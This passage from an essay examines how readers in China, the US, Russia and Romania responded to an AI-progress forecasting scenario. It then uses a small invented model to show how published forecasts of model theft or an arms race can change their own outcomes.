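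On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site where one discussion of the scenario had over 155,000 views, many users objected to China's role as the villain. Some dismissed the whole forecast as "semi-science fiction" that might be meant to influence American policy. Their distrust of the political half seems to have made them distrust the technical half too. Another user took the scenario more seriously because of Kokotajlo's past predictions, but he earned his record mostly on technology, so it is weak grounds for trusting the political half.

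Some readers of Plan A have also judged its two halves separately. A columnist at Semafor accepted that AI could produce unprecedented growth, and thought that even today's models could drive years of it, but he compared the plan's politics to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly put aside self-interest and greed. Kokotajlo told him that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion. In *На земле только и говорят, что об ИИ*, a columnist for the Russian newspaper Kommersant recalled Kokotajlo's successful predictions but doubted that countries were ready to regulate AI or even discuss it.

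A change to the technical half can also make the whole warning seem less urgent. In January 2026, after the authors moved their forecast for fully autonomous coding to the early 2030s, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 ran a story under the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). The broadcaster had presented a changed date as reassurance about survival. Ten months later, the authors moved their forecast for automated research back to 2027.

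These are individual cases, and nobody appears to have measured the effect. The people who comment on a scenario are also unlikely to be typical of its readers. Researchers could run a fairly simple experiment by giving every participant the same account of AI progress, varying at random whether the governments in it race, cooperate or don't appear, and asking how likely the AI progress is. People might reasonably give different answers depending on the version they read, since a race could speed AI up, so the researchers would also need to ask for their reasons.

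### Forecasts that change what they predict

Sarma and colleagues list *reflexivity*, the way forecasts shape what they predict, among the limits of current methods. A small invented model shows what this does to a forecaster's record. Suppose the chance that a state steals a model is 60% if nobody publishes a forecast. If someone publishes a forecast with probability *f*, companies improve their security and the chance becomes

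P(theft) = 0.6 − 0.4f

A forecaster who publishes 60% lowers the chance to 36%, and will usually look like an alarmist. To be accurate, the forecaster would have to publish the number that is still true after people have read it, which is 0.6/1.4, or about 43%.

For a race, the effect runs the other way. Suppose the chance is 30% without a forecast and

P(race) = 0.3 + 0.4f

with one. Publishing 30% raises the chance to 42%. The accurate forecast is 50%, because 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. Someone who published it would have an excellent record over many such cases, although 20 of those 50 percentage points would be due to the forecast itself. A correct prediction of a race is therefore no proof that its author only observed events.

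Nobody knows how large either effect is. Writers can make it easier to tell a mistaken warning from a heeded one by stating their assumptions in advance. For example, the forecast "We expect a theft by 2028 if security stays at its present level" can't be wrong if security improves, because its condition wasn't met.

This kind of condition protects a forecast from unfair scoring, but it can also prevent the forecast from being tested. Lifland and colleagues predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody substantially slows development, and in the same post they call for the industry to pause. They also warn that if companies build such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. If companies follow their advice and pause, neither prediction will be tested.
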